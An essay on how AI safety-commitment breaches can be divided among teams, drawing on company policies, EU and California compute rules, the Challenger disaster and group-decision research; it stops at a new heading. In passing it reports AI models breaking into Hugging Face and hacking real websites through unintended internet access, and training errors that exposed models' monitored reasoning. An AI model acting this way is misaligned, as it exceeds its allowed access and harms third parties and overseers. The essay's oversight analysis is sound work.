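# How a breach of an AI safety commitment can be spread across teams so that no employee sees it whole

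## Safety commitments, teams and secrecy inside AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI models have published commitments about how they will build, test and use those models. A typical commitment requires the company to run certain tests or put stronger safeguards in place when a model reaches a threshold, which is a stated level of computing power or capability. Outsiders can rarely check whether a company has kept its commitments, so much of the hope for enforcement rests on employees noticing and reporting breaches. But the facts that make up a breach can be split among teams, so that each team sees only a part that looks harmless. This division may be deliberate, tolerated by managers, or unintended.

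A hypothetical company has promised to finish evaluating any markedly stronger model before its staff start using it. (An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do.) One Monday, the reinforcement learning team saves a new version of its model, called a checkpoint, that writes code noticeably better than the last one. It passes the checkpoint to the team that maintains the company's internal coding assistant, which swaps it in as it has done with a dozen earlier checkpoints. The infrastructure team approves a request for more chips to run the assistant, and the security team approves the access list, which is correct. The evaluation team is on day four of a fourteen-day test plan and on schedule for the public launch, the only deadline anyone has given it. By evening, eight hundred engineers are using a model whose evaluation has ten days left, so the company has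 broken its promise even though all five teams did their jobs properly.

The breach shows only when someone compares the day staff began using the model with the day testing ended, and that is nobody's job. Small lapses over dates do happen. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its own safety policy, it found four shortfalls, one of which was finishing a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The delay hardly matters, and nothing suggests that separate teams held the facts. Still, one lesson Anthropic drew was that it needed a better process for tracking its compliance.

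### What the commitments require

Whether the invented company did anything wrong depends on how it worded its promise. Real companies word theirs differently, most of all on internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this if-then structure in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that the capability levels were far more ambiguous than expected, that evaluations often could not settle whether a model had passed one, and that no company could meet the highest security requirements alone. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless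 of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit itself to following the recommendations, apart from a few promises that depend on competitors' behaviour.

Much of what remains binding concerns reporting. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering every publicly deployed model. The report must also cover any internally deployed model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either from misalignment (a model acting on goals its makers did not intend) or from automating research. A model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research inside the company always counts. If Anthropic determines between reports that it has such a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish an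 analysis. The policy therefore covers internal deployment, but the 30 days start when the company makes its determination, not when it first uses the model. If the invented company had adopted this wording, its actions that Monday might well not have breached the policy.

Nobody could apply Anthropic's threshold for automated research from inside one team, because the information it requires would be spread across several. The company would treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, within a factor of five, or if AI progress could have doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two used to. In the company's own illustration, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, which multiply to a ninefold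 gain in effective scale. Two such years compound to an 81-fold gain, so a doubled pace would mean a gain of about that size in one year. Anthropic must then judge whether the speed-up comes from automation or from extra hiring or chips. Finance would have the costs, infrastructure the computing figures, researchers the efficiency gains, and someone else the headcount.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is closer to the old if-then form. It tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. The framework covers agents deployed only internally if they are significant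 and represent a substantial increase in capability, and every model within its scope must go through a set of automated evaluations before deployment. The events of the invented Monday would therefore be a breach if the coding assistant counted as a significant agent. An internal advisory group decides doubtful cases.

OpenAI is now rewriting this framework. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the company's admission in August that the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. New rules have come out piecemeal since:

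- On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made a new monitoring system mandatory for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as its model Sol. For a stronger model, Astra, the duty extends to all use with tools.
- On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level, which calls for stronger safeguards.
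- On 28 September, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to codify this.
- On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

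OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework applies to models deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. An employee who wanted to know what OpenAI had promised about a model in internal use would have to compare half a dozen documents, even before finding out which teams hold the relevant facts.

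The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses what the company calls critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews the case for its safety before external launch. For the levels that concern advanced AI research, it extended that review to large-scale internal deployments. The White House accord of September 2026 adds a promise of outside auditors to the companies' own commitments.

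### Who does what

AI companies publish little about their teams' daily work, and team names and boundaries differ between companies. But the stages of the work are much the same everywhere, so it helps to follow a model through them.

In pretraining, the first stage, researchers choose the data and the size of the model, then start a run that may last months. They monitor whether the model's errors fall as predicted, investigate when they don't, and save checkpoints along the way. The reinforcement learning team then trains a checkpoint further by giving it tasks, scoring its attempts and strengthening whatever scored well. This team writes tasks, fixes faulty scoring and compares checkpoints. Much of a model's skill at coding or at long independent work comes from this stage, so a model can change a good deal after the pretraining team has moved on.

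Both teams depend on computing infrastructure, whose engineers divide the chips among competing jobs and keep them running. These engineers see a training run as an entry in a queue, with an owner, a priority and a number of chips. They could use such entries to work out a model's total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it and the usual measure of training compute. But an engineer whose job is to replace a failed machine has no reason to do that calculation.

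Evaluation staff receive a checkpoint and test whether it can find security flaws, help a novice with a pathogen, or work alone for a day. They build and run the tests, argue about whether a poor score reflects the model or the test, and write up the results. At OpenAI, the write-up goes to the internal advisory group as a Capabilities Report. Outsiders may not even know whether a team exists. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

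The safeguards team mainly builds filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that flag suspicious activity. Security staff decide who may open which files, keep the access logs and look for intruders, including employees. Some alerts are designed to reach several teams. In the monitoring system that OpenAI introduced in August, an alert of the highest priority goes to the safety, security and research teams at the same time. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These alerts respond to something a model has done, so a missed evaluation does not trigger one.

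Product teams turn a model into something people can use, and they focus on features and launch dates. Internal tools teams do similar work for their colleagues. Finance staff approve chip contracts and charge computing costs to budgets, so they know what a project costs, but they often see it under a code name and seldom know what the model can do. Legal staff negotiate contracts, prepare filings for regulators and maintain the text of the safety commitments. At OpenAI, senior safety, security and compliance officers may propose updates to the governance framework, and the legal function oversees those updates. The lawyers therefore know the wording of a commitment better than anyone, but they learn what happened on a training cluster only if somebody tells them.

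All of this happens outside AI too. Any organisation of a few thousand people splits up its work, and when these teams don't know something about each other, it is usually because they are busy.

### Why companies keep teams apart

Compartmentalization adds to the ordinary division of labour by limiting each employee's access to the information they need for their own work. An employee of the invented company who was curious about the evaluation might find that they could not open the folder containing the results.

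The best-known example is OpenAI's "tenting". *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI was developing projects inside "tents" open only to staff formally admitted to each project. The restrictions covered code, data and conversation between teams, and they applied to o1, a model developed in 2024. OpenAI also put fingerprint scanners on sensitive labs, cut parts of its infrastructure off from outside networks and blocked internet connections by default. It reportedly sped up these measures after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a rival model in January 2025 that it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output.

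Tenting made cooperation harder. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper. The person added that over time the company gave more people access to the particular things they needed. This all comes from anonymous accounts from mid-2025, and the arrangements may have changed a good deal since.

In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic described several clearance levels for staff, a data classification system, and role-based permissions for sensitive material such as training techniques. Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who did need the weights would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and confirm the request on a hardware device, and the access would be temporary. Anthropic said the measures were meant to limit how far an attacker could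 get from any one point of entry and to reduce the risk from insiders. Many of them were already in place when it published the plans.

The case for this kind of secrecy is strong, especially for people who worry about dangerous AI. A thief who copies a model's weights can strip out its safeguards, and the company cannot recover it. Companies are also not confident that they can keep out the best-equipped thieves. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND's judgment that security against top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". In May 2025 Anthropic revised its then-current security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that the threats the standard addressed did not depend much on theft. Its recommendations to the industry are far stricter for models that could automate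 research. Under them, no insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", should gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require strong internal compartmentalization, tight controls, monitoring, or some mix of them.

AI models are themselves a reason to restrict access to information inside a company. Anthropic lists compartmentalization among the likely defences against sabotage by AI systems that a company uses heavily in its own work. An agent working for an engineer can often read what the engineer can read, so a company that opened all its records to its staff could easily end up opening them to its staff's agents too. Employees can also carry a training method out in their heads, which they can't do with a file of weights. If the method reaches a rival with weaker safeguards, the leak costs the company money and may make everyone else less safe. Letting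 all staff see everything would lower the risk of an unnoticed breach of a safety commitment but raise the risk of theft, which looks like a bad trade-off for the most dangerous models.

The argument for secrecy is much stronger for some facts than for others. Weights, training methods and the details of what a model can do with a pathogen are valuable or dangerous in the wrong hands. The date an evaluation ended is of little use to a spy, beyond hinting at when the next launch might come. Anthropic's outside reviewers are not allowed to disclose a model's architecture, cost or size, understandably, since a competitor could learn a lot from them. But some legal thresholds are set in computing power, which one would estimate from cost and size. In those cases, to know that a duty had begun, an employee would need a figure that the company has good reason to hide from rivals.

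Anthropic had committed to sharing unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who hold regular clearance. In July 2026, version 3.4 of its policy changed this requirement to at least 200 employees, with the rest receiving a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information relevant to its risk assessment was sensitive enough to merit "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grew. That is a fair reason, but the policy also relies on people who read the unredacted report to object if the public version leaves out something important, and the change allows Anthropic to have fewer of these readers.

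## How one breach becomes several ordinary-looking tasks

A breach of a safety commitment usually consists of several facts that are all true at once. For example, a model crossed the threshold, its evaluation was unfinished, and staff used it anyway. Models cross thresholds regularly, and companies plan for it. Evaluations take time to finish, and staff use models every hour. None of these facts is a fault on its own, so a team that knows only one of them has nothing to report.

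The words "its" and "it" add a fourth fact, that all three statements are about the same model over the same period. If the unfinished evaluation was of one checkpoint and staff were using another, the company may have kept its word. The fourth fact can be the hardest to establish, because teams often name and date things differently.

A claim of breach like this one is true only if every part of it is true, so it is easier to clear a company than to show a breach. The evaluation team can rule out a breach by itself if it finished its tests before anybody else received the checkpoint, but to establish a breach, somebody has to have the evidence for every part.

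*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly splits the job of checking states' compliance into separate goals. An inspector would have to confirm that declared models came from the training runs claimed for them, check the evaluation results, account for the use of known data centres and rule out hidden ones. Genuine test results are little use until someone shows that the tested model is the one that was trained. The paper considers states determined to conceal violations, but a company can leave the same gaps by accident.

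### Computing power spread over training stages

A hypothetical company pledges to evaluate any new model before its training passes 10²⁶ floating-point operations. The pretraining team uses 6 × 10²⁵. A data team then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to have an existing model write synthetic data, in this case practice problems with worked solutions. The reinforcement learning team uses 3 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is 10% over the limit, although no team used more than 60% of the limit.

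If the data team finishes before reinforcement learning starts, the running total is 8 × 10²⁵ when that last stage begins and passes the limit two thirds of the way through it. The company breaks its pledge at that point without anyone doing anything unusual. The reinforcement learning team's own counter shows 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the limit, and the evaluation team sensibly plans to test the finished model a few weeks later.

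Each team would need to know the other two totals, that all three belong to one model, and which computing counts. The most detailed public answer to that last question is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act. The general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. Pretraining and reinforcement learning count, and so does generating synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible, in which case it may be impossible to tell apart from other data on the internet.

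California's rule is shorter. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of the state law SB 53, the count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications to the model, a list that does not include generating synthetic data.

| Work | FLOP used | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
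|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10²⁵ | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁵ | Counts, unless the data is public | Not listed |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10²⁵ | Counts | Counts |
| Total | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ (9 × 10²⁵ if the data is public) | 9 × 10²⁵ |

So the same model is over 10²⁶ FLOP on the European count and under it if only the items California lists are counted. A lawyer could still argue that making the data is part of the training run that uses it, which would put the model over 10²⁶ in California too. If the company's pledge says only "10²⁶ FLOP of training compute", either count could apply, and the teams may not know there is a choice.

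The legal thresholds also differ. SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations, but the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, which this model passed a sixth of the way through pretraining. The synthetic data therefore doesn't change the company's duties in Europe. The European counting rules matter in this example only if the pledge adopts them. They also aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

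Computing spent on discarded data is easy to leave out of the total. If a team generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the computing behind all 100, because the team needed all of them to find the 10. Suppose the hypothetical data team keeps one sample in ten and, for its own budgeting, records only the computing behind the samples it kept. It would report 2 × 10²⁴ instead of 2 × 10²⁵, and the three stages would add up to 9.2 × 10²⁵, which is below the limit. A company that adopts the European rule therefore needs a figure that its data team may have had no reason to keep. There is also a reasonable argument for not counting discarded data, since much of it never reaches the model.

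Adding up all the compute the project used would instead give too high a total, because the Commission leaves out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of reward models, which score another model's attempts. It also leaves out the training of a "parent" model whose outputs a developer uses to train a second model, a technique called distillation. The infrastructure team can see how long every job ran, but it would have to ask what each job was for.

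Still, the sums are not hard. The European Commission describes two standard methods, which draw on what different teams know. Infrastructure staff can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Researchers can use an approximation for large models of a common design:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

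Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the invented company's pretraining figure. Running 20,000 chips for 70 days at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second each comes to almost exactly the same amount. If the two teams ever compared their answers, a large gap would be worth investigating.

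Both methods are rough, and the guidelines accept an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. An honest estimate of 8.5 × 10²⁵ would be acceptable for a true figure of 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the estimate for a model 10% over a limit of 10²⁶ could fall on either side of it without anyone cheating. The Commission expects companies to write down their assumptions and uncertainties, which a reviewer can then check.

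European rules also make it harder for a company to claim that nobody knew the total. The Commission expects a provider to estimate the total across all stages before a large pretraining run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider should keep monitoring its actual and expected use throughout the model's life. Once it has passed the threshold, or knows that it will, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. The invented company would be most exposed if it made its estimate before anyone had planned the synthetic data and never revisited it.

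An overshoot of a tenth probably matters very little for how dangerous the model is, because nothing special happens to a model at 10²⁶. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". But the company has lost a check that it promised to make before knowing whether the check would find anything.

### An evaluation that ends after use begins

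The facts can be spread out over time even when everyone agrees on what counts. The dates below show the earlier Monday example happening more slowly, with the same promise in force.

| Team | Date | What the team sees | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 2 March | It saves checkpoint 41, its best yet at coding | Who will use the checkpoint, and when |
| Evaluation | 4–25 March | It tests checkpoint 41 and finishes on schedule | That staff outside the team already have it |
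| Internal tools | 9 March | It switches the coding assistant to a model listed as "assistant-next" | That this is checkpoint 41, and that testing runs until 25 March |
| Infrastructure | 11 March | It grants the assistant more chips | Which model the chips are running |
| Security | 12 March | It extends access from 40 engineers to 800, all of them entitled to it | Whether testing has ended |
| Legal | 20 March | It approves a statement that the company tests models before deployment, after product staff confirm that nothing has launched | That 800 colleagues are using the model |

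The breach lasts 16 days, from 9 to 25 March. To establish it, an investigator needs the date of the switch, the date testing ended, and the fact that "assistant-next" is checkpoint 41. The entries from infrastructure and security show how widely staff were using the model. That helps an investigator judge how serious the breach was, but neither the entries nor interviews with the whole infrastructure team would establish that it happened.

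From 26 March, anyone who inspects the company finds a fully tested model in use by authorised staff, which is what the company promised. Only dated records can show that the steps happened in the wrong order.

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally before releasing it to a small group of customers, and the dates raised questions of this sort. In a forum discussion, *From Claude Mythos‘ system card*, a commenter pointed out that internal use had begun on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published both a Risk Report and the new policy governing such reports. The report should have mentioned Mythos only if Anthropic had already determined that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The commenter thought Mythos clearly did pose such risks, but conceded that this might not have been clear that day.

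Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) repeats an admission that the company was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when it first chose to deploy the model internally. The most worrying behaviour in the early pilot appeared during complex internal work, not in the evaluations. So there may have been no breach, and possibly no team had the missing information about the risk, because it did not exist yet.

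The case also complicates the rule that testing comes before use, because a company learns some things about a model by using it. The invented company could plausibly say that its first 40 engineers were part of the testing. That defence gets weaker at 800, but the point where it fails depends on what the company meant by "use".

### Names, definitions and partners

Teams often know the same model by different names. The reinforcement learning team uses a run number, the tools team calls it "assistant-next", and the lawyers use its future product name, if it has one yet. Each team would need a list matching these names to tell that they refer to the same model.

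Public documents can add another name. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on a model that Anthropic calls only "Model 2" in its August Risk Report. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) relayed that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Such a label isn't improper, but an employee who works with the model under another name has to know which model "Model 2" is to compare the published account with their own experience.

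The European Commission addresses the naming problem by defining a model broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and everything the provider later develops from that run is still the same model, so renaming a checkpoint doesn't make it a new one. But a test of an early checkpoint could then appear to cover a much stronger later one, since both are legally the same model. To address this, the Commission requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing them throughout their lifecycle, which again requires someone to know which version each test covered.

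Ambiguous words cause similar trouble, especially "deployment". An engineer who switches a tool to a new model will say that she has deployed it. A lawyer trained on the AI Act may be thinking of "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. When the invented company's legal team asks whether the new model is out yet and product staff say no, both are using the word correctly, but the lawyer would need to ask whether anybody at all is using the model.

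A model can also be marked "evaluated" after weak tests. Another shortfall in Anthropic's first-year review was that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic disclosed this in its internal report and judged the risk of badly underestimating its models to be low. A manager who sees only the word "complete" on a schedule can't tell a thorough test from a weak one. The testers can, but they may not know how thorough the policy required the tests to be. In one area, the policy called for a safety margin that the tests were not explicitly designed to establish.

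Even Anthropic's threshold for automated research, the doubled pace of progress described earlier, was ambiguous at first. In April 2026 Anthropic explained that the wording in version 3.0 could be read as doubling the pace at which AI capabilities advance or as only doubling researchers' productivity, and that it had meant the pace. Under the old wording, a team surveying colleagues about their productivity and a team tracking model capabilities could have reached opposite conclusions about whether the company had crossed the threshold, and each could have quoted the policy in support.

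The facts can also end up in different organisations. Suppose the invented company hires an outside firm to do the reinforcement learning. The firm knows that it used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP but not what went into the model before that. The company's finance staff see an invoice for services that doesn't list any chips. Under the European guidelines, work done "on behalf of" the provider belongs to the same model, so the firm's computing counts towards the model's total. To apply that rule, the firm would need the model's history and the company would need the firm's computing logs.

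If the second organisation is a subsidiary, staff may not agree on who has the duty. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, California's law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. When one subsidiary does the pretraining and another does the rest, employees of each could honestly believe that the other is the developer.

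Outside workers can also use a model heavily without the company's ordinary safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that the filters had been off for these chats for eleven months. One team may have known all about this, so it may not have been a breach divided across teams. But a contractor in that position sees a model that answers questions, and to recognize a breach would need to know which filters the company has promised to run, and for whom.

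### Weak clues and facts that mean nothing alone

In some divided breaches, every team has a small reason for suspicion. The pretraining lead, for example, has used 60% of a limit with two stages still to come. How much would it help to combine these clues?

Suppose that, before anyone looks, the chance of a breach is 2%. Each of five teams then notices something that is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if there is a breach as if there isn't. Statisticians call that 1.5 the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule says to convert the starting chance into odds and multiply:

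- **No clues:** the odds are 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.0204, which is a 2% chance.
- **One clue:** the odds are 0.0204 × 1.5, or about 0.031, which is a 3% chance.
- **Five independent clues:** the odds are 0.0204 × 1.5⁵, or about 0.155, which is a 13% chance.

Someone with one clue, or even all five, is right to think that there is probably nothing wrong. But with all five, there is a 13% chance that the company has broken a public promise, which is surely enough to justify a few questions. It would take ten such clues to make a breach more likely than not.

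This assumes the clues are independent. If five people are uneasy because they all heard the same rumour, they have one clue between them, and the chance is back at 3%. Anyone who collects suspicions from several teams needs to find out where each one came from.

Other breaches give nobody any reason for suspicion. Suppose the company tests one checkpoint and releases another. The evaluation team's form lists checkpoint 41, and the release team's form lists checkpoint 42. Checkpoint numbers are arbitrary, so 41 is equally likely to appear on the evaluation form with or without a mix-up. Its likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and the chance of a breach stays at 2%. The same is true of the 42 on the release form. But anyone who compares the two forms can see that the company released a checkpoint it had not tested. Multiplying the two ratios, as with the weak clues, would give 1 × 1 = 1 and miss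 the breach, because all of the evidence is in the mismatch.

These two situations call for different remedies. When each team has a weak clue, a company can do a lot by making it easy to raise small doubts and having one person hear all of them. That doesn't help with the mismatched forms, because neither team has a doubt to raise. A conscientious evaluator could check every line of the evaluation form and find nothing wrong. Only a routine comparison of the records, done whether or not anyone is worried, will catch the mismatch.

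Real cases will often be a mixture. In the March timeline, the evaluation team's end date means nothing by itself, but if an evaluator notices that the office coding assistant has suddenly become much better, that is a clue, and perhaps a strong one.

### Deliberate, tolerated and accidental breaches

The March timeline is consistent with an accidental, a tolerated or a deliberate breach. The breach was accidental if nobody compared the dates. The company tolerated it if, for example, an evaluator asked on 13 March whether the assistant was running checkpoint 41, and a manager who knew that it was replied that this was only a pilot and did nothing more. The breach was deliberate if a director who knew both the promise and the testing schedule told the tools team to go ahead anyway. The six teams' entries could be identical in all three cases, so an investigator needs the messages as well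 as the logs to look for the evaluator's unanswered question or the director's instruction.

Tolerated breaches may be the most common of the three, though nobody has counted. They require only a manager who thinks the rule was not meant for the case at hand. Mowshowitz expects roughly this behavior from leading companies. He thinks that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. He believes companies should keep to their thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because that is the purpose of a commitment.

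The best-documented candidate for an accidental case is an error in how Anthropic trained several of its models. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff and automated monitors can read it for signs of misbehaviour. In reinforcement learning, software called reward code scores the model's attempts. If that code can see the reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, whatever the model is actually doing. Anthropic therefore says it does not train against its models' written reasoning.

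In April 2026, however, Anthropic disclosed a technical error that had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether it had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. The company had checked its training tasks beforehand for scoring that a model could exploit and fixed numerous faults, but some problematic tasks still got through. It concluded that the technical error and others reflected a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models.

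Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate error that had exposed the reasoning in a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's training samples, under 0.01%. Mowshowitz lists further exposure of reasoning among the failures Anthropic disclosed in August. He also notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that three of these instances led to the hacking of real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records.

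It is less certain whether the reasoning error was a divided breach. It departed from a stated practice, which is weaker than a commitment with a threshold, and Anthropic has not said which teams knew what. Redwood Research guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking that all of them had avoided it. If that is right, each group saw a scoring program that worked, and the people who relied on the written reasoning did not see the programs.

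Redwood Research estimates that noticing the problem in the earlier models should have taken one person a few hours. Reading 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have been enough. Since 8% of episodes were affected, the chance that 100 random samples would include none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. In either case, the reader would have had to know that the reasoning was not supposed to be there.

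## Why people who hold one part seldom ask about the rest

In the March example, the evaluation team could have found out which model was behind "assistant-next" by sending the internal tools team one message. No rule prevented this, but people in large organisations can leave questions like this unasked for years, even when lives depend on the answer.

### Known damage before the Challenger launch

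The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, where the cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed it. NASA already knew that O-rings sometimes came back damaged. Its engineers had examined the damage after earlier flights, written it up and presented it to their superiors.

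The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger disaster using an archive of more than 200,000 documents. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she found that managers had followed NASA's rules on passing safety concerns upwards. The usual explanation had been that managers worried about the schedule overruled their engineers and broke those rules. Vaughan concluded that the disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct. Over several years, the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters had come to accept more and more damage through a series of decisions that each looked reasonable.

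Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" to explain why nobody outside that group stepped in. She means the ways an organisation's structure, and its relations with its regulators, keep people from knowing or understanding what goes on inside it. The booster group saw the damage first-hand. After each incident it found a local cause and fixed it, and the next flights showed no such damage. Everybody else received the group's conclusion that the boosters were an "Acceptable Risk". The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior officials relied on briefings and summaries, and they could challenge only what the group showed them. NASA also sent its risk assessments out widely before each launch, but busy people don't read everything, and readers in one specialty can miss a problem described in the language of another.

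NASA had tried to guard against this. Its Flight Readiness Review brought all parts of the organisation together before a launch, including people whose only job was to find flaws in other groups' analyses. They did this aggressively, but they depended on the booster group for the engineering, and when that group defended its position with numbers, they came to believe it.

On the evening before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold forecast by telephone. The contractor's engineers recommended waiting. NASA managers found errors in the engineers' hastily prepared charts and challenged them harshly, and the contractor's staff went off the line to confer. When they came back, the contractor's managers had reversed the engineers' recommendation. Nobody in Alabama or Florida knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers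 didn't know that people there expected a cancellation. Some participants kept quiet about information that might have changed the outcome, in some cases because they had not worked on the boosters recently and deferred to those who had.

The engineers also had the data to win the argument. After the disaster, two investigators for the Presidential Commission, neither of them an engineer, compared damage with temperature across all the launches. The Commission counted damage on all four flights with O-rings at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage about 1 time in 300. The pattern is hard to see without the undamaged flights, and people had no reason to bring up a flight just because it was undamaged.

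At NASA, the reports of damage had gone up the hierarchy, and the people who wrote them believed their own conclusions. In a cover-up, by contrast, somebody understands what the facts mean and hides it from others. An investigator looking for a liar in a case like NASA's will not find one, and the threat of punishment does little to deter people who think they are following the rules. Vaughan cites a review by the criminologist Peter Grabosky of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed evidence that anyone had carefully weighed costs and benefits.

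Vaughan may be too lenient toward the managers. They heard specialists advise against launching and pressed them to justify the advice, and she grants that schedule pressure shaped how everyone thought. Structural secrecy better explains why outsiders missed the problem for years than why the people on the call went ahead with the launch.

### Groups that talk and still miss the answer

In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested how well groups combine what their members know. Groups of four students discussed three candidates for student president and chose one. Candidate A had the most good points, and when every member had read everything about all three candidates, 83% of groups chose A. In other groups, the researchers divided the same information among the members so that A looked worse to each of them than A really was. Together, the members still had all the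 facts and could share them, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

Stasser and Titus later offered a simple explanation. If each person who knows a fact has a chance *p* of mentioning it, and *n* people know it, then:

chance that the fact comes up = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each member of a four-person group independently has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Discussions therefore tend to go over what everyone already knew. When a breach is split across teams, each important fact may be known to only one team.

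The result has held up well. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies with 3,189 groups, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than fully informed ones. Whether they talked face to face or by computer made no difference. Money doesn't seem to help either. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008), participants were paid for choosing the best candidate, but their groups still found it less often than they would have by guessing.

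The explanation is less settled. Lightle and colleagues' analysis suggests that memory is the cause, because their participants could not share facts they had forgotten. Forgetting should matter less in a company, where people can look things up. Other experiments suggest that almost half of groups would fail even if every relevant fact were shared, because people judge new facts by the opinion they already hold. Most employees already believe that nothing is wrong.

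It is also fair to object that the researchers arranged the facts to mislead, and nobody knows how often facts are divided that way at work. Stasser and Dennis Stewart also found in 1992 that groups do better when they believe their clues point to one definite answer. The question of whether testing ended before use began does have one. But the students at least knew they were there to decide something together. In the March example, nobody had called a meeting, and none of the six teams knew there was anything to decide.

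### Small roles and unasked questions

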